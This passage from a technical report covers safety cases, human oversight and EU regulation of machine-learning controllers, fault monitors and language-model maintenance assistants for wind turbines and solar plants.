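Paterson and colleagues list uses of AMLAS in healthcare, road vehicles and aerospace, but none in wind or solar. The following hypothetical safety case concerns the wake-steering controller from the previous section, which ordinary software limits to offsets of 15 degrees either way, changes of 1 degree per ten-second step, and 274 hours a year with an offset.

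The top claim is that, at this site, steering adds no more than 5% a year to the fatigue damage on any turbine's blades and keeps dangerous overspeeds below one per 10,000 turbine-years. Five subclaims support it.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption most likely to break |
|---|---|---|
| Every command stays within the limits, whatever the network's output | Code review; tests with extreme, random and missing outputs | The wind vane reads correctly |
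| Steering within the limits keeps blade fatigue within the budget | Load simulations; strain gauges on a steering turbine and the one behind it; a count of hours with an offset | Steering raises blade loads by no more than 10% |
| The protection system works independently of the controller | Wiring diagrams; yearly trip tests; a check that nobody can change its limits remotely | No shared cause, such as ice or a maintenance error, affects both |
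| Steering does not make emergency stops more frequent | Counts of stops and of high rotor speeds, with steering on and off | The trial includes the weather that causes stops |
| If the controller fails, the turbine turns back to face the wind | Rehearsed crashes, frozen outputs and lost connections | The fallback still works after each software update |

None of these subclaims requires the network to choose good offsets. A poor choice costs revenue, but the limits cap the resulting damage. If the owner retrains the network, the tests of the limits, protection and fallback remain valid, and so do the load simulations, provided they assumed the worst offsets the limits allow. The counts of emergency stops have to start again.

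The wind vane is probably the weakest point in the case. With a vane error of 10 degrees, a commanded offset of 15 degrees can become 25, so load simulations at 15 degrees no longer apply. A loose vane can therefore undermine the subclaims about both limits and fatigue. The owner could estimate each vane's error before steering begins, repeat the estimate regularly and run the load simulations at 25 degrees.

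The fatigue budget is nearly as fragile because damage rises steeply with load. If steering raises blade loads by 15% instead of 10%, 274 hours of steering a year add about 9.5% to the annual damage, almost twice what the owner accepted. The budget also has to include the hours when a steered wake covers half the rotor of the turbine behind, because the wake can damage that turbine while its own counter stays at zero.

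Direct evidence about emergency stops is hard to obtain. If overspeed protection normally acts once every ten years on each turbine, 34 turbine-years with steering contain only three or four such events, too few to detect a 50% increase. Counting less extreme events, such as rotor speeds above 105% of rated speed, gives an earlier and clearer signal, provided they have the same causes as the overspeeds that trigger protection.

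### When a worse controller raises risk

The frequency of accidents depends on both the controller and the protection. When demands are rare, it is approximately

accidents per year = demands per year × chance that protection fails on demand.

If a turbine's overspeed protection faces one demand every ten years and has a 0.001 chance of failing on each demand, the turbine averages 0.0001 dangerous overspeeds a year. If a worse controller causes one demand a year, that rate rises to 0.001, even though the protection system is unchanged. To restore the original risk, the protection's chance of failure per demand would have to fall to 0.0001, an improvement of one safety integrity level.

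The product exaggerates the risk when demands are frequent. Suppose protection develops hidden faults at a rate of h = 0.002 a year, and technicians find and repair them in yearly tests. A fault is then present for half a year on average, which gives the failure chance of 0.001. If D is the number of demands a year, the accident rate is more precisely

h × [1 − (1 − e^(−D))/D].

| Demands per turbine | Accidents expected on 100 turbines in 25 years, simple product | With hidden faults and yearly tests |
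|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| One a year | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| One a month | 30 | 4.6 |

In this model, 100 turbines can have at most five accidents in 25 years, however bad the controller is, because their protection systems develop only five hidden faults in that time. Good protection therefore limits the risk, but the limit is about 20 times the risk with the original controller. The model also leaves out the harm from the stops themselves.

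### Does protection make the learned part irrelevant?

Pedersen and Steiniche argue that a reliable protection system makes it unnecessary to certify the controller, and for some hazards they are nearly right. If the protection system measures rotor speed with its own sensor, can turn the blades in time from any condition the controller could create, and is needed no more often than its designers assumed, then the network's inner workings hardly matter for overspeed. The worked case relies on this reasoning, and without it the owner would need those 34 turbine-years or more.

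Fatigue is the clearest counterexample. A controller that raised blade loads by 10% year-round would use up a 20-year fatigue life in less than eight years without triggering the protection system.

Shared sensors and other shared causes of failure undermine the argument even for overspeed, and more frequent demands raise the risk as just calculated.

Protection also can't respond to a hazard it doesn't sense. An overspeed sensor does not detect a technician whose hand is near the yaw drive when the nacelle starts to turn, or the extra load that a steered wake puts on another turbine. If a faulty update makes a whole farm stop at once, each turbine's protection may work perfectly while the grid loses the farm's output. In some solar plants, the protection itself uses a learned model. If an inverter relies on a neural network to detect arcs, the only backup may be a fuse, which a series arc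 usually won't blow because it does not raise the current.

Developers therefore have to make the argument separately for each hazard. Bragg and Habli also caution that excessive safety constraints could reduce overall safety under some conditions. The cap on blade pitch in the previous section is an example.

### A monitor that replaces inspections

A fault detector needs a simpler safety case than a yaw controller only while inspections stay on their existing schedule. Suppose the owner wants to inspect the blade bolts once a year instead of every six months because a learned monitor checks for signs of loosening between inspections. The safety case's top claim would then be that loose bolts are no more likely to go unnoticed for dangerously long than under the old schedule.

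| | Yaw controller with limits | Monitor that replaces inspections |
|---|---|---|
| What a wrong output does | Wastes energy or adds limited wear | Leaves a dangerous fault in place |
| What stands behind it | Limits, fallback and protection system | The next inspection, now six months later |
| Main evidence | Tests of ordinary software and hardware | Detection of real faults in that component |
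| Assumption most likely to break | The wind vane reads correctly | Loosening bolts change the signals early enough |

If the monitor misses a bolt fault, no overspeed trip or software limit can compensate, so this safety case depends on the learned model's accuracy. The owner has to go through every AMLAS stage for that model. The monitor could also count as a decision-support tool within the scope of IEC 61508. If the owner relied on it at SIL 1, the lowest level, it would have to miss fewer than one dangerous fault in ten, but the detector in the test on 13 turbines missed 13 of 18.

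Showing a miss rate that low takes 29 detections in a row, as calculated earlier. Few owners have records of 29 loose blade bolts on one type of turbine, and loosening bolts on a running machine to test detection is unacceptable. Simulated faults can supplement the records, but only if someone knows how a loosening bolt changes the signals. Until that evidence exists, a sensible compromise is to lengthen inspection intervals only for parts whose failure costs money but does not endanger anyone.

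Detection is also only part of the claim. If an analyst dismisses a loose-bolt alarm as another false one, the bolt stays loose. The safety case therefore needs evidence about how people respond to alarms, including late at night and after months in which nearly every alarm was false.

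## What human supervisors can and cannot catch

An operator who notices every alarm and always chooses the right response can still act too late. A human response prevents harm only if

alarm delay + time to notice + time to decide + time for the machine to act < time until harm.

Engineers can use the machine's design to calculate how much of this time it needs. The time people need depends on their workload, their training and how many earlier alarms were false.

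### Seconds, hours and months

Overspeed and electric arcs develop too quickly for a person to intervene. A rotor that loses its generator at full power can reach its structural limit in about 3.5 seconds, as calculated earlier, and a certified arc detector must cut the current within 2.5 seconds. An operator in a distant control centre would still be reading the alarm by then. More staff or better training would not change this, so a safety case cannot name a person as the fallback for these hazards. People can still approve the trip limits and test the protection system beforehand. Afterwards, they can look for the cause, examine the machine and decide whether it may restart.

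Human responses also fail too often to replace overspeed protection. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator for sites such as chemical plants, an owner may count an operator's response to an alarm as a safety function. If the owner claims that it cuts risk by more than a factor of 10, a stricter standard applies. The function includes the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses, and all of them have to work. Suppose the sensor and alarm work 99% of the time, the operator responds correctly 90% of the time and the equipment works 99% of the time. The whole function then works

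0.99 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 88%

of the time and cuts risk by a factor of about 8.5. The overspeed protection in the previous section's example had to cut it by a factor of 1,000.

A person can be the fallback when there are minutes or hours to respond, but someone has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. If hail is approaching and the operator does not respond, the trackers should stow. A stopped turbine should stay stopped until someone approves a restart.

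| Time available | Examples | What a person can do | What acts if nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Overspeed, electric arcs | Approve limits beforehand; examine and restart afterwards | Protection system |
| Minutes to hours | Hail, high wind, restart | Confirm, delay or override | A preset safe action |
| Days to months | Worn bearings, weak solar strings | Investigate, order parts, schedule repairs | Fixed temperature limits and routine inspections |

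When a bearing warms over several weeks, an engineer has time to compare it with those in neighbouring turbines and request vibration data. The engineer still has to pick out the real fault among many false alarms.

### Who needs what

Each of these tasks needs someone with the right information and the power to act on it. Whatever the law requires about human oversight (see the next section), an owner has to fill at least four roles.

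| Role | Information needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Control-room operator | Which controller is running, what it is commanding, how much time remains, and what happens without a response | Switch to the fallback, stop the plant, refuse a restart |
| Reliability engineer | Model errors, vibration data, maintenance history and recent upgrades | Order an inspection, or reject an alarm with a written reason |
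| Site technician | The suspected fault, and which remote and automatic functions can still move the machine | Lock the machine, stop work, keep the machine out of service |
| Model owner | Model version, training data, missed faults and rejected alarms | Withdraw the model from use |

Control-room staff often have to act on faults within minutes. In Renewable Energy Industry's *Deutsche WindGuard tops 1 gigawatt under technical management*, a manager at the German service company says its round-the-clock control centre lets staff detect faults in real time and start corrective action immediately. To do this with a learned controller, staff need to know when its backup has taken over. A screen that shows only wind speed and power might look the same whichever controller is running.

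The first three roles already exist in the industry. The Energy Institute's *Wind turbine system safety rules* (2026), a template from a British professional body, defines an operational controller, several grades of technician and the engineers who approve their procedures. It has no role for the owner of a learned model, so a company that adopts the template has to add one.

Any of the four should be able to take a learned controller out of service if they suspect it is unsafe, but returning it to service should require the model owner and a second person.

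### Restart while someone is inside

A turbine that has stopped for a minor fault may restart through an automatic reset or a command from a remote control room. Learned software can also make it move. A wake-steering program might turn the nacelle while a technician is working on the yaw drive, or a fault model might clear a stop because its score has fallen back below the threshold.

The usual defence is lockout/tagout, in which workers isolate the machine from its energy sources and fix a lock or warning tag to the isolating device. *Green Job Hazards*, a guide from the US federal workplace-safety agency OSHA, estimates that compliance with the lockout standard prevents 120 deaths and 50,000 injuries a year across all industries.

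OSHA (2007), an interpretation letter, considers a wind farm with more than 140 turbines whose electrical disconnects were at the bottom of the towers. A technician who climbed 200 feet (61 metres) and then found that a job needed isolation had to climb down to isolate the equipment and then climb back up. The company proposed that the technician instead radio a colleague at the base, who would switch off the equipment and attach the technician's personal tag. Both would repeat every instruction, and the technician would test the equipment before starting work. OSHA rejected this because technicians must place and remove their own locks or tags. It recommended installing isolating devices at the top of the tower so that technicians would not have to climb down.

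The Energy Institute's template applies the same principle to automatic control. For a typical job, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The technician contacts the operational controller and identifies the people present and the procedure they will use.
2. The controller checks that the procedure is valid and hands over control of the turbine.
3. The technician isolates the remote and automatic controls, locks them where practicable and attaches a warning notice.
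4. Every member of the team signs a briefing on the work area and the precautions.
5. When the work is finished, everyone withdraws before the technician returns control.

The template forbids relying on prearranged signals or time intervals for isolation. A two-hour software pause on yaw commands would therefore not be enough, since the job might take three hours. A maintenance setting in the control software is similarly weak because another program or a person elsewhere may be able to change it.

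The patent *Method for controlling a wind turbine with access hatch interlocks* describes a further layer of protection, in which switches detect when someone opens a hatch and then lock out control functions. One of the lockouts can be reset only by hand inside the nacelle. If a manufacturer adopted the design, it could protect a technician who forgets a step.

Incidents with ordinary automation show how such steps go wrong. The Energy Institute's *Misread control light causes high potential near miss* describes an undated case in which a technician misread an indicator and set the local/remote control switch incorrectly. The other isolations were correct and nobody was hurt. *Shared Learning Lock out and Tag out LOTO mandatory requirement* (2018), a safety notice from New Zealand, describes a technician who was covered in oil from a hydraulic system that the team had not isolated or tagged.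 The trainer had taught staff to follow the written procedure, but had not consistently told them to tag the valves. Supervisors need to check isolations on site as well as the paperwork, because a lock works only if technicians use it every time.

### An alarm load of 360 a day

Suppose a control centre monitors 500 turbines with a fault model that flags 0.5% of healthy ten-minute records. Each turbine produces 144 records a day, so the staff receive

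500 × 144 × 0.005 = 360 false flags a day,

or 15 an hour. If each takes ten minutes to check, the centre needs 60 hours of work a day to clear them.

According to Dunn and Sands in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems*, fewer than 6 alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable, about 12 is the most an operator can manage, and more than 30 is very likely too demanding. They acknowledge that not everyone agrees with these numbers. The magazine *Chemical Engineering* traces the maximum of 12 to the industry guide EEMUA 191 and the standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. This model alone would therefore overload one operator, even without the turbines' own alarms.

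Real loads can be much higher. The detector chosen in the test on 13 turbines flagged 13.5% of healthy records, which would mean 405 flags an hour across 500 turbines. Alarm loads can be high even without machine learning. In *Wind Turbine SCADA Alarm Pattern Recognition*, Chen, Qiu and colleagues cite four onshore farms of 30 to 40 turbines that averaged between 4 and 20 alarms every ten minutes, with peaks of 390 to 1,500. The farm figures date from around 2011, and newer systems may do better.

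A simple improvement is to take most model flags off the operator's alarm screen. Dunn and Sands reserve "alarm" for conditions that require a response and use "alert" for those that staff only need to know about. A flag for a slightly overheated bearing belongs on a reliability engineer's daily list, but exceeding the bearing's fixed high-temperature limit should still trigger an alarm in the control room.

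The list still has to be short enough to read. If a false flag has a 0.8 probability of being followed by another on the same turbine's next record, false flags come in runs that average five records, so 360 flags form 72 runs. The table compares ways of turning these runs into alarms. The last column assumes a real fault that gives each record an independent 0.6 probability of being flagged.

| Rule | False alarms a day | Average wait for an alarm about the real fault |
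|---|---|---|
| Every flag is an alarm | 360 | 17 minutes |
| One alarm for each run | 72 | 17 minutes |
| Six flags in a row | 24 | 8.5 hours |
| Twelve flags in a row | 6 | 8 days |

Grouping flags into runs removes four-fifths of the alarms without any delay. Requiring twelve flags in a row leaves very few false alarms, but a part that fails within a week could break before the alarm. Gück and colleagues' 72-step counter suits this fault better because one unflagged record does not reset it. It would raise the alarm after about 60 hours, and false runs this short would almost never trigger it. It still raised false alarms in the 13-turbine test, so false flags in practice can evidently persist much longer than assumed in this example.

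Grouping alarms across signals or turbines can reduce the load further. Leahy, Gallagher and colleagues group turbine alarms in *Cluster Analysis of Wind Turbine Alarms for Characterising and Classifying Stoppages* because the alarms usually arrive too fast for technicians to learn much from each one. But grouping can hide a real fault among alarms that have a harmless explanation. If a cold front makes 40 turbines raise the same alarm, an operator may dismiss all 40, including one with a failing pitch battery.

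Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise pitch faults from patterns of 31 alarms on one turbine, then tested it on four others. The maintenance logs for those four contained 173 pitch events. Their preferred version of the network reported 104 events, of which 29 matched the logs. So 28% of its reports were correct, and it detected 17% of the logged events. Staff who saw only those reports would have missed the other 83%. The network performed best on the two turbines whose running conditions the researchers thought were most similar to those of the training turbine.

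A few faulty alarms often cause most of the alarm load. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity. One of them went off 921 times in a week. Repairing the sensors or correcting the thresholds behind such alarms reduces the load without hiding anything.

### Ignored alarms and unquestioned advice

People who supervise an unreliable system may ignore a true alarm after too many false ones, or accept wrong advice because the system is usually right. Psychologists call the second tendency automation bias.

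The explosions at the Longford gas plant in Australia in September 1998 show how serious ignored alarms can be. Two people died, and Melbourne lost its gas supply for two weeks. According to the Energy Institute, the plant's operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. The plant used ordinary automation, and the 360 daily flags in the example above fall within its usual number of daily alarms.

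Experiments in simulated control rooms suggest that better tools can help operators. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. They divided them into four groups of 23:

- A baseline group with no added support.
- A group whose system filtered out non-critical alarms.
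- A group that also had its procedures on screen instead of on paper.
- A group that had both of these and advice from an AI system.

Each participant handled three faults. In the hardest, the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. The participant had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down for 18 minutes, after which a field operator was assumed to have repaired the cooling system. Some records of operators' behaviour, which a plant's ordinary logs could supply, helped to predict whether they would succeed. With only 23 people in a group, though, a success rate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only large differences between the groups.

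Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared 47 participants with and without AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They report that the advice reduced perceived workload and improved situational awareness. They also describe an earlier experiment in which a support system reduced both errors and decision time by 25% among 32 graduate students diagnosing faults at a simulated nuclear plant. None of these participants worked in wind or solar control rooms, and the formaldehyde scenarios tested faults in the plant but not in the AI's advice. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether an operator would notice when the AI was wrong.

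The experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) addresses that question more directly, although it concerns national security. Participants gave their own answer to an identification task, and most then saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. Some recommendations, selected at random, were wrong. This design shows which participants were wrong from the start and which were misled by bad advice. A wind company could use it with past alarms whose causes are known, showing engineers the data first and the model's diagnosis afterwards.

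Automation bias seems to depend heavily on the setting. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent, which is encouraging for experienced reliability engineers. However, according to the survey, bias can increase when the task is to predict an outcome, because such tasks are harder, and predictive maintenance is a task of this kind.

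### Whether explanations help

Developers often propose to reduce automation bias by having the model explain its output. For a bearing alarm, the explanation might list the signals that contributed most to the score. All the studies in that survey concern explainable AI, and nine of them found automation bias, which is evidence that explanations do not reliably prevent it.

An explanation can raise confidence without improving judgement. If q is the share of advice that is right, a the chance that a person accepts right advice and b the chance that the person accepts wrong advice, the share of correct decisions is

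qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

Suppose an engineer accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. The developer then adds explanations, which make all the advice more convincing, and the engineer now accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. If 90% of the advice is right, correct decisions rise from 70% to 85%. If only one alarm in 38 is real, as in the earlier example, they fall from 70% to 41%. Whether explanations help therefore depends on how often the model is right, but the engineer may feel more confident either way.

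Explanations are most useful when they give a person something to check independently. If the outside-temperature sensor reads too low, a fault model may flag a healthy bearing as too hot for the weather. A list of the signals that most influenced the model would describe its calculation correctly but still mislead the engineer. A plot that compares the sensor's reading with the one at the next turbine would reveal the fault in seconds. Before paying for an explanation feature, an owner should test it on both wrong and right alarms and count how often staff decide correctly, because a survey of their satisfaction or confidence would miss the problem.

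### Language-model assistants

Assistants based on large language models are starting to appear in wind maintenance. Windtech International's *Deutsche WindGuard adds AI assistant to asset management system* reports one such product. Turbit, a German wind-software company, advertises an assistant that can "automate and support daily work" in operations and maintenance. Neither Deutsche WindGuard nor Turbit appears to have published error rates for its assistant.

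Research has concentrated on maintenance logs, where technicians describe faults and repairs in free text. *Exploratory Semantic Reliability Analysis of Wind Turbine Maintenance Logs* (2025) uses language models to identify how power converters fail, infer the chain of causes behind repeated failures on one turbine, and find problems in the records. The models differed in their style of analysis, so an engineer might get a different account of the same turbine from another model. *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models on the simpler task of labelling log entries. Its error measure combines technical failures with content problems, including hallucinations (details the model made up).

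The benchmark has two limitations that matter to a maintenance team. It uses a curated set of the most informative entries, while many real entries contain too little information to classify. It also scores models by how closely they match a top-performing model and the consensus among models, so if they all misread the same abbreviation, they would still score well. An owner would need technicians to label a random sample of the company's own logs to learn the true error rate.

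Even a low error rate can seriously distort reliability figures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 log entries concern a blade bearing. A model finds all 20 but also gives that label to 2% of the other 980. It has labelled 98% of the entries correctly, but the bearing appears to fail about twice as often as it does. An engineer might replace sound bearings or look for a design flaw that does not exist. *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework* (2026) goes further and uses a language model to correct and enrich the logs. Anyone who does this should keep the technician's original words beside the corrected version, since those records may later serve as evidence for a safety case.

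*LLM-YOLOMS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to interpret the faults that another program detects. This could make a diagnosis easier to read, but the language model cannot interpret a crack that the detector missed. Its fluent text may also make a weak detection seem more reliable than its confidence score justifies.

It is sensible to let a language-model assistant read logs, manuals and alarm histories, and draft work orders or suggest checks with links to the records it used. A person should approve each work order. The assistant should have no account or network route that would let it reset a turbine, close an alarm, change a threshold or release a lockout. These limits are slightly stricter than the advice from CISA and ASD's ACSC against using language models for safety decisions, because closing an alarm looks like office work but can leave a dangerous fault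 in place.

### Approvals, overrides and withdrawal

Nobody can review every action of a learned controller. A wake-steering program that updates every ten seconds makes 8,640 decisions a day for each turbine, so a person should approve its limits and let it work within them. Individual approval makes sense for rare actions with larger consequences. An owner might require one engineer's signature to curtail a turbine on a model's advice, and two engineers' signatures to lengthen an inspection interval or widen the controller's limits. Staff who have to approve hundreds of minor requests a day will soon approve them without reading them.

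Staff should be able to override the software immediately, and the system should record who did so, why, what the software had proposed and when the override expires. Without an expiry time, a temporary exception can last for years. Dunn and Sands describe the same problem with alarms that were taken out of service and never repaired. The override rate is also informative. If operators override a controller every day, it probably does not suit the site. A year without overrides may mean that the controller is excellent or that operators have stopped checking it.

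Drills can help distinguish between these possibilities and keep manual skills in use. Once a month, a shift could run part of the plant on its fallback controller, or respond to a simulated hail alert with the automatic stow disabled in the simulator. The drill should measure the time from the alarm to the correct action. If operators have ten minutes to respond to hail, an average of six minutes over ten drills is inadequate if one of them took fourteen. Some drills should take place at night and include wrong advice.

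Rejected alarms need their own review, because a mistaken rejection goes unnoticed until the part fails. Rechecking a random sample can miss many of these mistakes. With 24 false alarms a day, an engineer rejects about 720 a month. If a colleague rechecks 60 of them at random and finds no real faults, up to 5% of all rejections, or 36 a month, could still be wrong. It is more efficient to start from confirmed failures. After each one, the reliability engineer searches the previous months for flags on that part and finds out who rejected them and why. The owner can also test the analyst by adding recorded faults to the daily list without warning, provided someone removes them before a crew sets out.

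The model owner should be a named person with a deputy, and should be able to withdraw a model without asking the managers whose revenue depends on it. The owner should write down the conditions for withdrawal in advance, such as a missed fault in a safety-related part, an unexplained rise in flags, or an upgrade that the model has not been tested on. At night, the control-room operator must be able to switch to the fallback without waiting for the model owner.

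A controller is fairly simple to withdraw if the fallback works, but a fault model can be harder to withdraw because the company may have reduced its inspections since installing it. The withdrawal plan has to restore the old inspection schedule at once and identify every part that is already overdue under it. If the company no longer has enough technicians for those inspections, it may have to stop some turbines until it does.

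## What law and official guidance require

European law classifies AI largely by its intended purpose, so the same software can be almost unregulated in one use and strictly regulated in another. An owner who cuts inspections because a fault-detection model has found nothing may therefore change which laws apply to that model. The most important EU laws here are the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. Most of the relevant provisions do not apply yet.

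| Rule or document | Status in October 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: support for staff's understanding of AI | Binding | Applies now |
| Machinery Regulation | Binding, not yet applicable | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems in critical infrastructure | Binding, not yet applicable | 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Still to come, then binding | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
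| European Commission's guidelines on high-risk AI | Draft, and not binding even when final | Final version expected by the end of 2026 |
| Joint guidance from American, Australian and partner agencies | Voluntary | Published 3 December 2025 |

Three cases show how the two laws work: a maintenance predictor that warns of a failing gearbox bearing, a wake-steering controller that changes yaw offsets within fixed limits, and a learned protection function that decides when to stop a turbine. The third case is hypothetical because no turbine is known to use such a function.

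### The safety-component test

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be classed as high-risk through a list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. According to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, the requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, data governance, technical documentation and record keeping.

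The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also include human oversight, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* notes. Broadly, people must be able to supervise such a system while it is in use. For a protection function that has to act within seconds, this can only mean that people control its limits, its testing and the restart.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on the definition of "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended with effect from 27 July 2026. A component can now qualify in either of two ways:

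- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

The second criterion was already in the Act. The amendment defined what counts as a safety function and added three paragraphs to Article 6, two of which are directly relevant here. Paragraph 1a excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, automation, quality control and similar tasks. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by calling such a controller an optimiser.

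The learned protection function is clearly a safety component, because its purpose is to prevent an accident. The maintenance predictor probably isn't one if technicians keep inspecting the gearbox as before. If a vendor sells a similar model as a substitute for inspecting blade bolts, that model looks much more like a safety component, because its purpose is partly to stop blades from coming loose.

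The wake-steering controller is the hardest to classify. Its purpose is to produce more energy, so whether it is a safety component depends on what happens when it fails. A failure mostly wastes energy or adds wear if the offset limit and independent overspeed protection are working, but without them it could overload a blade until it breaks. The definition does not specify whether to assume that these other protections work. Hardly any controller is a safety component under that assumption, but a great many are without it.

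It is also unclear whether damage to property alone is enough. The definition mentions property, but paragraph 1b refers only to "health and safety". A controller that wears out its owner's blades early without endangering anyone could therefore fall inside or outside the category, depending on how a court reads the two provisions together.

### Designated owners

According to the Florence School of Regulation, the Commission's draft guidelines for electricity supply also limit this category to AI systems intended for electricity companies that a member state has designated as critical entities under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The directive covers providers of essential services, which can include electricity producers.

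A learned protection function could therefore be high-risk at a designated utility's wind farm but not at a small cooperative's, even if the turbines were identical. The rotor is equally dangerous at both farms, so this condition makes more sense as a way to protect the electricity supply than as a way to protect technicians. It also creates a problem for vendors, who have to settle a product's intended use before they know every buyer.

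### The Commission's draft examples

The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of examples, includes these:

| System | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance for gas pipelines | No | It does not directly control safety functions, and existing safety systems work independently |
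| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on critical grid functions, such as shutdown procedures | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Anomaly detection that warns a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Forecasts of grid imbalance, for example every 15 minutes | No | There is no direct link to harm, although errors could affect grid stability |
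| Recognition of heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | If it misses one, the bridge could collapse |
| Patrol robots in heating plants | No | They can only detect problems, not intervene |

The two anomaly detectors are very hard to tell apart, because both find unusual patterns in grid data and inform a person who may then act. The bridge monitor and the patrol robot are also hard to reconcile, because the Commission exempts the robot for only detecting problems, which is all the bridge monitor does. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, human involvement does not by itself keep a system out of the high-risk class, so a vendor can't avoid the requirements just by adding an "approve" button.

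None of the examples concerns a wind or solar plant. The gas-pipeline example suggests that an ordinary gearbox predictor is not high-risk, but that reasoning relies on safety measures that work without the predictor. It no longer holds if the owner uses the predictor to justify removing one of them. A program that advises a control room whether to stop a turbine could resemble either of the two grid detectors. The closest guidance for wake steering is the general exclusion of performance optimisation, which does not cover how to judge the consequences of a failure.

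The final guidelines do not appear to have been published as of early October 2026. The consultation closed on 23 July, four days before the amended definition took effect, so the draft's examples illustrate the old wording. The European Commission describes the examples as incomplete and open to updates. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

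### Is the test too narrow?

The Florence School of Regulation reports that researchers and industry groups often consider the definition too narrow. They worry that it exempts uses such as demand-side management, in which software shifts customers' electricity use to match supply. This criticism predates the 2026 amendment, which was meant to narrow the test further. The Commission's forecasting example supports the critics, because the Commission exempts the system while accepting that its errors could affect grid stability.

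The European Parliament and Council justify the narrower test by saying that the old definition was unclear and could classify systems as high-risk without good reason. They also found that the Act was creating a heavier compliance burden than expected. Their argument is persuasive for the bearing predictor, because if the only harm from a missed fault is a ruined gearbox, the full high-risk requirements would add expense without making anyone safer. A small vendor might withdraw a useful product rather than comply.

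The narrow test works less well when an owner uses a product differently from what its provider intended. For example, an owner might buy a fault model sold for planning repairs and later use it to replace safety inspections. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the owner can take over the provider's legal duties. The original vendor must normally hand over documentation and information about known failure modes. Under the 2026 amendment, however, the vendor does not have this duty if it clearly specified that the product should not be turned into a high-risk system. The owner could then have to prove the safety of a model without access to its design documents, so it is worth reading the vendor's terms before changing the inspection schedule.

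The classification also doesn't determine who pays after an accident. The Florence School of Regulation notes that the EU's revised product-liability law covers software, but that some losses, such as damage to the electricity network from a malfunctioning AI system, fall under national rules that differ between countries.

### The December 2027 start date

The requirements for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

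Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a vendor lawfully sells the first unit of a model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, possibly for years, as long as the design does not change significantly.

The amendment does not specify whether retraining counts as a significant change. Counting it would give owners a reason to keep an outdated model in service, but excluding it could allow a model to learn quite different behaviour and stay exempt. Owners can reduce the uncertainty by asking the vendor to state in advance which updates it regards as design changes, though an authority might disagree with the vendor.

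In all three cases, companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's technical knowledge and the setting in which the AI is used. The amendment removes any need to guarantee a particular level of knowledge, so a wind company has considerable freedom in how it trains its control-room staff.

### Learned safety functions in machinery

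*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers assemblies of linked parts with a drive system and at least one moving part, a description that fits both wind turbines and motorised solar trackers. Its coverage does not depend on whether the owner is a critical entity, unlike that of the AI Act's critical-infrastructure category.

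Manufacturers can often assess their own machinery, but six categories need an independent assessment, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Two of the six concern machine learning. One covers safety components and the other covers systems embedded in machinery, in both cases where they have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure a safety function. The assessment of an embedded system covers only that system, so a learned emergency stop in a turbine would not by itself require an independent assessment of the gearbox or tower.

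The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A protection function that keeps learning on the turbine is clearly included, but engineers would probably freeze its model before installation. Intertek (2025), the testing company, argues that frozen models count too. In its view, the risk comes from behaviour that is learned rather than programmed, and freezing the model does not remove that risk. Intertek sells AI assessments, so it would benefit from this interpretation. Still, the regulation gives it some support, because one reason for listing a technology for independent assessment is uncertainty about how to assess its risks, and that uncertainty also applies to frozen neural networks.

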